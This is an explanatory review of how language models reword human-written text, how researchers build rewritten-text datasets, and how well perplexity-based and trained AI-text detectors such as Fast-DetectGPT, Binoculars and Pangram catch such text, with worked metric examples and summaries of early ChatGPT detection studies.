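# Rewriting human text with a language model: how it is used to make machine text, and whether AI detectors catch the result

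## What is rewritten human text, and how do AI detectors judge a text?

Rewritten human text is text written by a person and then reworded by a language model, with its meaning kept. A language model, such as the one behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. People make rewritten text when they paste in a draft and ask for a better version. Researchers also make it, often in bulk, when they need "machine-generated" writing to test AI detectors, which are programs that score how likely a text is to be machine-written. Rewritten text is awkward material for such a test because the model chose most of the words to express a person's ideas.

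An invented passage makes the difference easier to see.

| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Human original | The ferry was forty minutes late on Tuesday so I walked round the harbour and counted boats. Eleven had names. Best one: *Second Mortgage*. |
| Model's rewrite of the original | On Tuesday, the ferry arrived forty minutes behind schedule, so I took a stroll around the harbour and counted the boats. Eleven of them had names, and my favourite was *Second Mortgage*. |
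| Model's text from the topic "waiting for a late ferry" | Waiting for a delayed ferry can be a surprisingly peaceful experience. As gentle waves lapped against the dock, I found myself appreciating the small details of harbour life. |

The rewrite keeps the forty minutes, the eleven names and the joke. The text written from the topic has none of them and could describe any harbour. In the rewrite, the content origin (the source of the ideas and facts) is therefore human, while the wording origin (the source of the words) is the model. Perrone and Romano (2026) base the whole design of *ARB*, a test set for detectors, on this distinction. The text written from the topic is direct generation, because both its content and its wording come from the model. If a model then paraphrases that text, the result is rewritten machine text, and both origins are still the model.

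The amount of rewriting also varies. A model told only to polish the original might add a comma after "Tuesday", turn "Best one" into a full sentence and change nothing else.

Some mixed text can be divided into human and machine parts. If the ferry passenger had written one paragraph and a model had added the next, there would be a boundary between them. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) calls such text heterogeneous. The rewrite in the table is homogeneous mixed text, which has no such boundary because the person and the model both contributed to every sentence. Even if a model replaced every word with a synonym, the person's contribution would remain throughout the passage.

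### How common is it?

The best figures on ordinary use come from OpenAI's records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) applied an automated classifier to a sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that in about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked the chatbot to modify their own text rather than write new text.

That two-thirds figure covers more than rewriting in the sense used here. It includes editing and critiquing, translation, and the generation of arguments and summaries, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Editing or critiquing supplied text, the category closest to rewriting, accounted for 10.6% of all messages and writing as a whole for 28.1%, so that category made up about two-fifths of writing requests. Some of those users presumably wanted only comments. The sample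 of 1.5 million conversations covered only consumer plans, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Company accounts may well differ, since writing was the most common use at work even among consumers. The data are from mid-2025, but writing was still one of the three leading uses in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

The students studied in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) don't fit this pattern. The paper sorts their logged ChatGPT messages into five categories, and the smallest is requests to reword, polish or translate the student's own text. These requests are concentrated in writing-heavy courses, where a typical message is "reword this: the flaws and inherent nature of humans to turn to war."

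There is indirect evidence for academic writing. In *GPT Editors, Not Authors*, DeHaan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined whether researchers use models to edit whole papers or to write particular parts of them. They took 2,408 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2023 and May 2025 and joined each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. To identify model-style wording, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo regenerate sections of papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They then scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the regenerated versions than in the originals. Finally, they used an algorithm that detects change points to measure how much the high-scoring words clustered within each paper, as they should if an author had pasted in a model-written paragraph.

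DeHaan and colleagues found that, after allowing for length, papers with more model-style wording did not have it spread any less evenly than the rest (the correlation was −0.02). Papers that scored higher for this wording in the abstract also tended to score higher in the introduction and conclusion. The researchers conclude that authors who use a model mostly use it evenly, as an editor or translator would.

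The title overstates the evidence. DeHaan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a paper written entirely by a model from one edited entirely by a model, because both would look equally even. Their bunching measure is also fairly insensitive. When they tested it by adding a model-written paragraph to a human text, the score rose by less than half a standard deviation on average, so a modest number of papers with pasted-in paragraphs could have gone unnoticed. The evidence does still show that papers did not usually have a clean boundary between human and model passages, which is a reason to take homogeneous text seriously.

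### Likelihood-based detectors

A detector usually has only the finished text to work from. A company can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, while its model generates text, but this requires the company's cooperation, and watermarks are not covered here. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) divide detectors that use only the text into those that look for statistical signatures of machine writing and those that learn from labelled examples.

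The oldest signature is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. The detector feeds the text to a model and reads off, at each position, the probability the model had given to the word that actually comes next. (Strictly the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities over the L tokens of the text:

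log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token i, given all the tokens before it)

If four words in a row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their log-perplexity is 1.04. Replacing the last word with one that has a probability of 0.001 raises it to 2.42. People often choose such unlikely words. Models do so less often because their training consists largely of reducing log-perplexity, so a low value suggests that a machine wrote the text.

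Perplexity alone is not good enough, for a reason Hans and colleagues call the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is quite predictable to a reader who knows the request. But a detector has only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysics" repeatedly appear together, and its perplexity was above the average for human text. Rewritten human text should raise the same difficulty, because the hidden request contains somebody's entire draft. If the draft mentions a boat called *Second Mortgage*, the name is about as improbable after the rewrite as before it. Perplexity can also make human text look machine-written. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, note that this happens with the Declaration of Independence because it was in the models' training data.

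Newer detectors correct for how predictable the text could have been in the first place. Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, introduced, compares each word with the alternatives that might have stood in the same place. It works in three steps:

1. At every position, keep the preceding text as it is and draw many alternative words (10,000 by default) from a language model's predictions.
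2. Compute the log-probability of the actual passage, and of the passages made up of the alternatives, using the same fixed context.
3. Subtract the alternatives' average from the actual passage's value and divide by the alternatives' standard deviation.

Bao and colleagues call the result conditional probability curvature. If the actual passage has a log-probability of −200, and the alternatives average −230 with a standard deviation of 10, the curvature is 3. In their data, machine text typically scored around 3 and human text close to 0. They attribute the difference to models favouring statistically likely words in each context, while people choose words to express a meaning, without that bias. The older DetectGPT tested a similar idea by making about a hundred altered copies of each passage and scoring each one separately. Fast-DetectGPT needs far fewer model runs, which makes it about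 340 times faster.

Binoculars, the detector from Hans and colleagues, makes its correction with a second model. It divides the text's log-perplexity by a "cross-perplexity", which measures how improbable one model's next-word predictions are, on average, under the other. Because the two models are close relatives (Falcon-7B and a version of it tuned to follow instructions), the cross-perplexity estimates how improbable a machine's own choices would be at each point in the text. The GPT-4 passage about a capybara astrophysicist raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low, at 0.73. Binoculars labels a text as machine-written when the ratio is below 0.901.

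The two methods are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Both compare the improbability of the actual words with the improbability expected from a model's predictions, one by subtracting and the other by dividing. Neither uses any information about where the ideas came from. Hans and colleagues describe their score as an estimate of how likely it is that a similar language model could have produced the text, so it mostly measures wording.

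### Trained detectors

Developers build a trained detector by collecting texts labeled as human or machine and adjusting a neural network until it separates the two. They don't specify which features the network should use, so what it learns depends heavily on which machine texts they collected.

Pangram, a commercial detector, is well documented, though by the company itself. Emi and Spero began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, which keeps most machine text out of the human set. For a human document in the training set, they had a language model write a "synthetic mirror", a machine text closely matched in content, so that the network could not separate the two by subject matter alone. In the company's benchmark, a model proposed a title for a human essay and then wrote a new essay under that title. This is direct generation, with the human text used only to produce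 the title.

Generating a machine-written mirror for all 28 million human documents would have cost too much, and most of the pairs would have added nothing to the training, because the network classified them correctly almost from the start. So Emi and Spero ran the partly trained detector on the human documents, added the ones it wrongly flagged as machine-written to the training set along with their mirrors, and trained it again. They report 99% accuracy on 1,976 documents.

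Trained detectors may fail on text unlike their training data. Bao and colleagues tested a detector that OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2, a much older model. Given a ChatGPT news article and a human one, it rated the ChatGPT article more likely to be machine-written about 85% of the time. With stories, that fell to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Emi and Spero checked Pangram for the same weakness by keeping all email out of its training data and then testing it on the Enron company's archive. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of the human emails and missed about 2% of the machine ones. This suggests that Pangram can handle a new genre, but not whether it can handle a new way of making machine text, such as rewriting.

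### Counting a detector's mistakes

Both kinds of detector give a text a score and flag it as machine-written if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more machine texts but also flags more human ones, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. Emi and Spero, like Perrone and Romano, therefore set the threshold so that it flags 1% of human texts, and report the share of machine texts caught. This is called the detection rate at 1% false positives, or TPR@1%FPR.

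The other common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The 85% and 55% for the old OpenAI detector were AUROCs.) It can look excellent for a detector that catches almost nothing at a tolerable false-positive rate. Take an invented test with 100 human and 100 machine texts:

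| Score | Human texts | Machine texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |
| 95 | 0 | 10 |
| 90 | 4 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 90 |
| 20 | 95 | 0 |

Pairing each of the 100 machine texts with each of the 100 human texts gives 10,000 pairs. The ten machine texts that score 95 each outscore 99 human texts, which makes 990 pairs, and the ninety that score 60 each outscore 95, which makes 8,550. The machine text therefore scores higher in 9,540 of the 10,000 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.954. But a threshold that flags only 1% of the human texts must be above 90, where it catches only 10 of the 100 machine texts. A threshold of 50 catches all 100 but flags 5% of the human texts.

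Real detectors show a milder version of this. On stories by ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99 and caught 87% at a false positive rate of 1%. On stories by GPT-4, the AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.96, but Bao and colleagues had to allow a false positive rate of up to 10% to catch 89%.

A 1% false-positive rate is not automatically safe either. Emi and Spero measured a rate of 9.24% for a rival detector, Originality, and call it too high to be practical because most documents are human, so most of the ones it flags will be human too. The same can happen at 1% if the detector catches few machine texts. If the invented detector, with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, checks 10,000 essays, 500 of them machine-written, it flags 50 machine essays and 95 human ones.

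Hans and colleagues test Binoculars at a much stricter false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. They argue that AUROC alone is inadequate for judging detectors because false accusations do the most harm. But measuring performance at strict thresholds takes a lot of human text. In the invented test, the 1% threshold depends on a single human essay. If one of the four human essays that scored 90 had scored 96, the detection rate at 1% false positives would have fallen from 10% to zero, while AUROC would have fallen only from 0.954 to 0.953.

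## How is machine text made from human text, and why not just ask for new text?

Asking a model for new text is the easiest way to fill the machine half of a dataset, but the results differ from human writing in ways that have little to do with who chose the words. Emi and Spero list differences in topic, length and default level of sophistication. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) compares the abstracts of scientific papers with "naive" machine-written ones. Human abstracts from 2012 averaged six sentences, while those by GPT OSS 120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, averaged fourteen. The model's sentences were also longer, so its abstracts had more than two and a half times as many words. A program that only counted words would look like a good detector on these abstracts.

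Researchers get round this by starting from a human text and passing some of it to the model. Take the ferry passage again, which is 24 words long:

| Method | What the model receives | What stays the same | What can still differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic prompt | "Write about waiting for a late ferry." | Subject | Facts, structure, style, often length |
| Continuation | The topic, plus "Start with: The ferry was forty minutes late on Tuesday" | Subject, opening words, some of the style | Everything after the opening |
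| Synthetic mirror | "Write a diary entry of about 24 words called *The Late Ferry*." | Subject, genre, rough length | Facts and structure |
| Outline, then expand | "Late ferry; walk round harbour; boats with names. Dry tone, 24 words." | Subject, main events, tone, rough length | Any detail missing from the outline |
| Rewriting | The whole passage | Subject, facts, rough length | Wording and sentence structure |

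A model given a topic prompt has to generate nearly all of the content itself. Perrone and Romano took their topics from the human texts: the summary of a BBC article, the prompt that a Reddit story had answered, or the first two sentences of a web page. They also gave the model a target word range, but the machine texts averaged 237 words, compared with 297 for the human texts.

Synthetic mirrors also match other details of the human text that are easy to copy. For a review, Emi and Spero put the star rating, business name and word count into the prompt. They also use continuation, where the model carries on from a human opening, because this steers it towards the original's style and makes human and machine text harder to tell apart. But the "machine" text then begins with human sentences unless someone removes them.

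The outline method gives the model more of the original text's content. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (2025), a model extracted a plot summary and the tone, style and length of each of 280 paragraphs of *New Yorker* flash fiction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote new paragraphs from these notes. The paper credits Emi and Spero and uses their term, "synthetic mirror". However, a plot summary contains far more of the author's content than a title or a star rating does, so the name of a method doesn't reliably show what went into the prompt.

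There is also no obvious point at which the content stops being the model's own. *IdeaLens* (2026) has models write from six levels of source material. It classes the results as "model ideas" at all six levels if the source is machine-written, but only at the two lowest if the source is human-written. At those two levels, the model gets little more than a topic, or a genre, an audience and a tone.

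Rewriting is at the far end of this scale. If every human text in a dataset has a rewrite with the same facts, a classifier can't use topic to tell human from machine text and has to learn from the wording. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their detector in *MELD* on 1,476,558 pairs, each made up of a passage from a scientific paper and a rewrite of it, matched on topic, field and length.

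The drawback of rewriting is that human material stays in the machine class. A rewritten news story still has the reporter's facts and statements from the same people, and the rewrites in Li and colleagues' pairs keep every equation and citation key. A detector that treats this material as evidence of a human author is not entirely wrong. Rewritten text is therefore good for testing whether a detector recognises a model's wording, but it is a poor substitute for essays that a model wrote from a title. Some datasets include both rewritten and new text. In MIRAGE, the benchmark from *DetectAnyLLM* (2025), each model both generates and revises texts, with the same mix of academic writing, email, websites, news and comments for both tasks.

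### Choosing the human texts

Researchers first need text that no language model has written or edited, and most rely on the date to find it. Liang et al. (2025) treat papers up to 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release, as free of its influence. MIRAGE draws mostly on collections from before 2021 and cleans the later ones. Li and colleagues are stricter and require every recorded version of a paper to predate 1 January 2021. This excludes papers that an author posted in, say, 2019 and then polished with a model in 2024.

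More recent text is risky to use as a human baseline because language models may have written or edited some of it. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) tracked changes in vocabulary across more than 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. It estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, or about 200,000 papers, as reported in Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*. Anyone who used the 2024 abstracts as a human baseline would count a false positive each time a detector correctly identified a model's wording. Li and colleagues found a similar change when they ran their detector on 5.9 million scientific texts from 2016 to 2026. Its scores were stable through 2022 and rose from 2023.

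In TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing*, Fırat Mıhcı, a computational linguist who founded the company HumanizeMy.ai, gives a more dramatic account, arguing that one model can rewrite another's draft until the usual signs of AI writing disappear. The draft can then be approved by a human editor, published as human writing, and used to train later detectors and models. In Mıhcı's study of 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026, words associated with AI rose after late 2022 from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience, but only from 0.9 to 1.3 in mathematics.

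These counts fit the view that human baselines in some fields have changed, but they are weak evidence for the rest of the argument. You can't tell from a word count whether a second model rewrote anything. Authors who asked ChatGPT to tidy their abstracts, or who picked up the words from their reading, would produce the same increase. The PubMed study is the better source for the size of the contamination.

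Well-known text collections from before 2021 are probably in the training data of many language models, so a likelihood-based detector can mistake their contents for machine text, as can happen with the Declaration of Independence.

### Choosing the model and the instruction

Downloadable models let other researchers repeat the work exactly. Perrone and Romano used four small ones for this reason, and warn against extending their results to commercial systems without further tests. Thai and colleagues used three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept a fourth model, Llama 3.3, out of the training data so they could test on an unfamiliar one. The whole dataset of about 68,000 examples cost them roughly $530 to make.

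The record should include the exact model version, because companies revise and retire commercial models. It should also include the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word, because changing it could change a likelihood-based detector's scores even if the instruction stayed the same.

The instruction matters at least as much. Here are three common kinds with invented results, all starting from "The staff was slow and the soup arrived cold":

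| Instruction | Possible result |
| --- | --- |
| "Polish this." | The staff was slow, and the soup arrived cold. |
| "Rewrite this for clarity." | The soup was cold when it arrived because the staff was slow. |
| "Change the wording, keep every fact." | The service was slow and the soup came cold. |

Polishing adds a comma. Asking for clarity produces a smoother sentence, but it also adds the claim that slow staff caused the cold soup, which the diner never said. Most detector tests need the same content in different words, and only the last instruction specifies that.

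Perrone and Romano use this last kind of instruction. They tell the model to "change wording and sentence structure where possible" while preserving facts, names and relationships, adding nothing, and keeping the text about the same length. They deliberately did not ask it to sound human, since that would have tested something else.

An experiment with a single instruction is clean but narrow. Thai and colleagues collected 303 editing instructions, most of them suggested by chatbots, ranging from "Fix any mistakes" to "Make it more descriptive". They used different instructions in the training and test data so that a detector could not do well just by learning the patterns that a particular instruction produces.

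### Removing bad outputs

Some models open with "Sure! Here is an essay" instead of giving only the text requested, and a classifier will learn that phrase and nothing else. Emi and Spero strip such openings, standardise quotation marks and spacing, remove emojis, and reject any output under 50 words, because most outputs that short are refusals. Li and colleagues randomly vary the line breaks and formatting marks in both human and machine texts so that a classifier can't use them to tell the two apart.

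Automatic checks found few obvious failures in Perrone and Romano's dataset. Of 21,600 machine texts, 0.64% had fewer than 50 words, 0.08% looked like refusals, 0.03% were not in English and 0.01% were exact duplicates. The researchers kept these texts in the dataset but gave enough information for others to remove them.

When a model refuses to rewrite a text, it is safer to drop the human original as well. Models tend to refuse texts on sensitive subjects, so keeping the originals would leave more crime stories in the human class than in the machine class, and a detector could again use subject matter to tell the two apart.

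Drift is harder to catch because a rewrite can change or lose a fact and still be fluent and the right length. Some datasets, such as APT-Eval, a collection of polished human texts, set a minimum similarity between source and rewrite. Perrone and Romano did not filter for similarity.

### Measuring how much has changed

The simplest measure is edit distance, the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn one text into the other, divided by the length. For example, changing "The staff was slow and the soup arrived cold" to "The service was slow and the soup came cold" substitutes two of the nine words, so the edit distance is 2/9, or 0.22.

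Jaccard similarity ignores word order and compares vocabularies. It divides the number of different words that the texts share by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The soup sentences use ten different words between them. They share six (the, was, slow, and, soup, cold) and differ on the other four (staff, service, arrived, came), so their Jaccard similarity is 0.6.

Neither number is reliable alone, as two more versions of the original sentence show:

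| Version | Edit distance | Jaccard similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The service was slow and the soup came cold | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| The soup arrived cold and the staff was slow | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| The staff was slow and the soup arrived hot | 0.11 | 0.78 |

Swapping the two halves of the sentence counts as a drastic rewrite by edit distance but as no change by Jaccard similarity. By both measures, the version with hot soup is closer to the original than the faithful paraphrase is.

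Embedding similarity helps check whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Replacing "staff" with "service" and "arrived" with "came" should barely lower it. But a rewrite that changes a fact can also score high. The sentence with hot soup easily could, because it is still about a slow restaurant, so names, numbers and negations need a separate check.

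The rewrites from Perrone and Romano had an average edit distance of 0.60, a Jaccard similarity of 0.46 and an embedding similarity of 0.89, which means heavy rewording with the general meaning mostly intact. They were also about a fifth shorter than their sources, despite the instruction to keep the length. The output limit may be part of the reason. It was 512 tokens, which is usually fewer than 400 English words, and a third of the sources had between 351 and 500 words, so some of the longest rewrites may have been cut off. Because rewriting does not guarantee matched length, researchers should report the actual lengths as well as the requested ones.

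Thai and colleagues use a measure called soft n-grams, which falls between word matching and embeddings. The score is the share of short phrases in the edited text that have a similar enough embedding to some phrase in the source. Three of the seven three-word phrases in "The service was slow and the soup came cold" appear word for word in the original, so exact matching gives 3/7, or 0.43. If near matches also count, such as "the service was" for "the staff was", the score rises to 1. Deleting half of a text and changing nothing else also gives a score of 1, because everything that remains has a match.

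To check these measures against human judgement, the researchers gave three people two edited versions of each of 100 texts and asked which had more AI editing. Both versions were within 15 words of the source's length, so people could not choose by length alone. The researchers then treated each measure as a fourth judge and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Excluding ties, alpha was 0.67 for embedding distance and 0.66 for soft n-grams. That is good enough to rank edits from light to heavy, but not to make fine distinctions between them.

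### Keeping pairs together and labels straight

Developers divide a dataset into splits, then train a detector on one and test it on another. A source and all its rewrites must go into the same split. Suppose there are four rewrites of the ferry passage, three in the training data and one in the test data. A network that has memorised the boat called *Second Mortgage* can label the fourth rewrite correctly without learning anything about wording, and its test score will be too high. If the human original is in the training data and a rewrite is in the test data, memorising the boat's name makes the network more likely to mislabel the rewrite as human.

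Shuffling individual texts at random makes this kind of leakage almost certain. The dataset from Perrone and Romano has thirteen texts for every source (the original and three from each of four models), and each text has an identifier that links it to the others. Li and colleagues also looked for leakage between datasets. They removed 104,660 near-duplicates of texts in their evaluation sets and excluded the papers they had trained on from their study of 5.9 million texts.

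A dataset needs a written rule for its labels, because rewritten human text can be labeled as machine text, put in a class of its own, or scored by how heavily the model edited it. A detection rate measured under one rule is a poor guide to performance under another. Perrone and Romano record separately where the content and the wording came from, so later users can apply whichever rule they need.

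Records can be mislabelled even when the labelling rule is clear. DetectRL is a widely used benchmark of scientific abstracts, news, stories and reviews, plus altered versions of each text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) compared its ready-made splits with the original records and found that two were faulty. Machine text was labelled as human in 336 of the 1,008 human-labelled records in an evaluation set, and in 10,847 of 32,574 in the matching training set. Both come to 33%, which suggests one systematic error in building the splits rather than scattered mistakes. These counts are from the paper's appendix; its main text describes the opposite error, human text labelled as machine. The original records were sound, and Shill and Nandi used those instead.

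An error of this size would ruin a test. A perfect detector gives every machine text a higher score than every human text. But if a third of the texts labelled human are actually machine texts, the detector can do no better than chance at telling those from the texts labelled machine, and its AUROC falls from 1 to about 0.83. Its detection rate at 1% false positives falls much further, from 100% to about 3%. At that rate it may flag only 10 of the 1,008 texts labelled human, and the highest-scoring of these are all machine texts. The threshold therefore has to be high enough to flag only 10 of the 336 mislabelled texts, and it catches only about 3% of machine texts overall. A detector trained on the faulty data would also have learned from thousands of wrong labels.

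### A use outside detection

Pairs of this kind are useful for comparing human and machine wording on the same subject. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study whether machine prose takes more effort to read. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra the full text of 500 news articles, ten by each of 50 authors. They told it to write a new, standalone article from each one "in your own words", covering the same facts and statements and adding nothing from outside. The model refused four because of sensitive content, and the researchers used the other 496 rewrites unedited.

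Cekini and colleagues predicted reading times for the original and rewritten articles instead of having people read them. They used a model they had trained on existing eye-tracking records, which show how long people's eyes rest on each word. The rewrites were on average 2.66% shorter than their originals, but the predicted time per word was 1.57% higher, at 233.4 milliseconds against 229.9. The predicted time for a whole article fell slightly, from 117.1 to 115.6 seconds. The more a rewrite shortened its source, the more the predicted time per word tended to rise.

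Pairing each rewrite with its original helps because two unrelated sets of articles could differ by 1.57% simply because one had more about currency markets. But the difference is only 3.5 milliseconds per word, and the prediction model is typically off by 15 or 16 milliseconds for a single text. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over 496 pairs, but a consistent error on machine prose would remain. The researchers tested the model's accuracy only on the texts in the eye-tracking collections, not on rewrites. Timing real readers on a few dozen of the pairs would settle whether the difference is real.

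## What did the first ChatGPT experiments find?

Researchers were testing detectors on rewritten text within two months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The models and detectors in these experiments are now old. Almost all the machine text came from early versions of ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate. But later work still uses the comparison these experiments introduced between text a model wrote from a prompt and text it reworded.

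### Restaurant reviews

Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub (2023), in *ChatGPT or Human?*, started with 1,000 human restaurant reviews, most of them a sentence or two long. ChatGPT wrote 395 more from requests such as "write me a two-line review about a restaurant that has some good aspects". It also rephrased each human review. For example, it changed "The one down note is the ventilation could use some upgrading" to "The only drawback at this restaurant is that the ventilation could be improved."

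The researchers tried two detectors. One was DistilBERT, a small language network that they trained further on labelled reviews. The other measured each review's perplexity with GPT-2 and flagged it if the value fell below a threshold, which they had chosen on the training data. (Perplexity here is the exponential of the log-perplexity defined earlier.)

| | Reviews from prompts | Rephrased reviews |
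| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean perplexity (human reviews: 84) | 34 | 47 |
| Accuracy of DistilBERT | 98% | 79% |
| Accuracy of the perplexity threshold | 84% | 69% |
| Human reviews DistilBERT wrongly flagged | 2% | 20% |
| Human reviews the threshold wrongly flagged | 11% | 28% |

The precision and recall figures imply that the test had about 1.4 rephrased reviews for every human one. A program that always answered "ChatGPT" would therefore have scored about 59%, only about 10 points below the 69%.

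Rephrasing moved mean perplexity about three-quarters of the way from the human value to the prompted one, but individual reviews varied so much that the result was worse than the averages alone would suggest. Perplexity reached 840 for the human reviews and 728 for the rephrased ones. Short texts increase this variation. Replacing one word that had a probability of 0.25 with one that has a probability of 0.001 raises perplexity by about 58% in a 12-word review, if nothing else changes, but by only about 3% in a 200-word abstract.

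Mitrović and colleagues also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word raised or lowered a classifier's score. In the prompted reviews, words such as "we" and "hate" pointed towards a human author, and "incredibly polite" towards ChatGPT. One of the rephrased reviews that DistilBERT missed complained of waiting over 30 minutes for a milkshake that was "nothing more than chocolate milk". The words "milkshake", "chocolate" and "milk" all counted as signs of a human author, and those details did come from a customer's experience. ChatGPT had no particular meal to describe when it wrote from a prompt, so part of the 98% accuracy on prompted reviews probably came from differences in content rather than wording.

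The researchers call the study preliminary, and it covers only one kind of very short text. They removed rephrasings that were exact copies of the original, but knowingly allowed an original and its rewrite to be split between the training and test sets. This leakage more likely lowered the 79% figure than raised it, because the two texts in a pair have opposite labels.

### Three datasets of scientific abstracts

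Larger datasets soon followed, three of them built from abstracts of scientific papers. *CHEAT* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used computer science abstracts from IEEE Xplore, a library of technical papers. *Check Me If You Can* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) covered computer science, physics, and the humanities and social sciences, and its dataset, GPABench2, grew to about 2.4 million abstracts. *Is ChatGPT Involved in Texts?* (Yang, Jiang and Li, 2024) used abstracts from language technology conferences for its dataset, HPPT.

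| Dataset | Human abstracts | What ChatGPT produced | Instruction for polishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHEAT | 15,395 | Abstracts from a title and keywords; polished abstracts | "Polish the following paragraphs in English" |
| GPABench2 | 150,000 | Abstracts from a title; second halves to follow a human first half; polished abstracts | "Please rewrite it for clarity", plus three longer prompts |
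| HPPT | 6,050 | Polished abstracts only | "please polish the following sentences" |

CHEAT also has a mixed class, which Yu and colleagues made by putting some of the original human sentences back into the polished abstracts.

Much of the text these papers call "polished" is closer to fully rewritten. Yang and colleagues tried both "polish" and "rewrite" in their instruction and found little difference in how much ChatGPT changed. In the first version of GPABench2, the abstracts averaged 190 words before polishing and 153 after, so ChatGPT was doing more than making minor corrections.

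### Existing detectors missed most polished abstracts

Liu and colleagues tested three online detectors on 300 pairs of human and machine abstracts for each task and field. The table gives the share of machine abstracts that each detector caught, averaged over the three fields.

| Detector | Written from a title | Polished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTZero | 43% | 8% |
| ZeroGPT | 76% | 10% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 71% | 6% |

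OpenAI's classifier could answer "unclear", and it did so for 51% to 66% of the polished abstracts, depending on the field. Liu and colleagues counted these answers as mistakes, so the classifier's errors on polished abstracts were more often "unclear" answers than wrong labels. ZeroGPT, by contrast, labelled 88% of the polished computer science abstracts as human-written.

Liu and colleagues showed 155 academics and students three abstracts each. The participants judged 49% of the abstracts correctly, no better than chance. They recognised 44% of the abstracts ChatGPT wrote from a title and 38% of those it polished.

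Yu and colleagues found a similar drop with five existing detectors. Accuracy ranged from 54% to 86% on abstracts written from a title and keywords, but only from 52% to 55% on polished abstracts. Guessing would give 50%.

HPPT has no fully generated abstracts, so Yang and colleagues used HC3, a collection of questions with human and ChatGPT answers, for comparison. They trained RoBERTa, a larger relative of DistilBERT, on HC3. It was 99.9% accurate on other HC3 answers but caught only 6% of the polished abstracts in HPPT. This is weaker evidence about polishing than the other two studies provide, because the genre also changed, from answers to abstracts.

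The 6% is also partly due to a badly placed threshold. The same classifier had an AUROC of 0.79 on HPPT, so a polished abstract usually scored higher than a human one, but not high enough for the classifier to flag it.

### Classifiers trained on polished text did much better

Yu and colleagues trained five networks on each class of abstract in CHEAT. The AUROCs were 1.00 for abstracts written from a title and keywords, at least 0.99 for polished ones, and between 0.53 and 0.88 for mixed ones. Of the five networks, RoBERTa scored highest on polished abstracts and lowest on mixed ones, so a detector that does well on text a model has reworded throughout may do poorly when some human sentences remain.

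CheckGPT, the detector from Liu and colleagues, passes a text through RoBERTa and classifies the output with a small trained network. In the first version of the study, its accuracy was above 99.9% on abstracts ChatGPT wrote from a title and between 98.4% and 99.1% on abstracts it polished. The false-positive rate on the polishing task was at most about 1.6%.

When Yang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on HPPT, it caught 99.5% of the polished abstracts in the test set, compared with 6% when trained on HC3. However, it also flagged 10% of the human-written abstracts, slightly higher than the false positive rate Emi and Spero called impractical in a rival product.

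Training on polished text was not enough to make every classifier good at detecting it. Liu and colleagues also trained simpler classifiers that used only word frequencies. One, a support vector machine, was 96% accurate on computer science abstracts written from a title but only 58% accurate on polished ones. A polished abstract keeps much of the source's vocabulary, so a detector has to use how the words fit together. Length may also have helped the stronger classifiers, since the polished abstracts were about a fifth shorter than the human ones.

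The same pattern appears in newer tests. In *DetectZoo* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT has an AUROC of 0.99 on text that ChatGPT generated, 0.73 on text it polished and 0.27 on text it rewrote. The last score means that the detector usually rated the rewritten texts as more human than the ones people wrote. ImBD, a detector designed for machine-revised text, has an AUROC of 0.985 on the polished texts and 0.87 on the rewritten ones.

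### The Polish Ratio

Yang and colleagues also wanted to estimate how much of a text ChatGPT had changed. They defined the Polish Ratio as the word-level edit distance between an original and its polished version, divided by the length of the longer one. They also tried a version based on vocabulary overlap. An unpolished human abstract has a ratio of 0. They trained a network to predict the ratio from the finished text alone, since a real user would not have the original.

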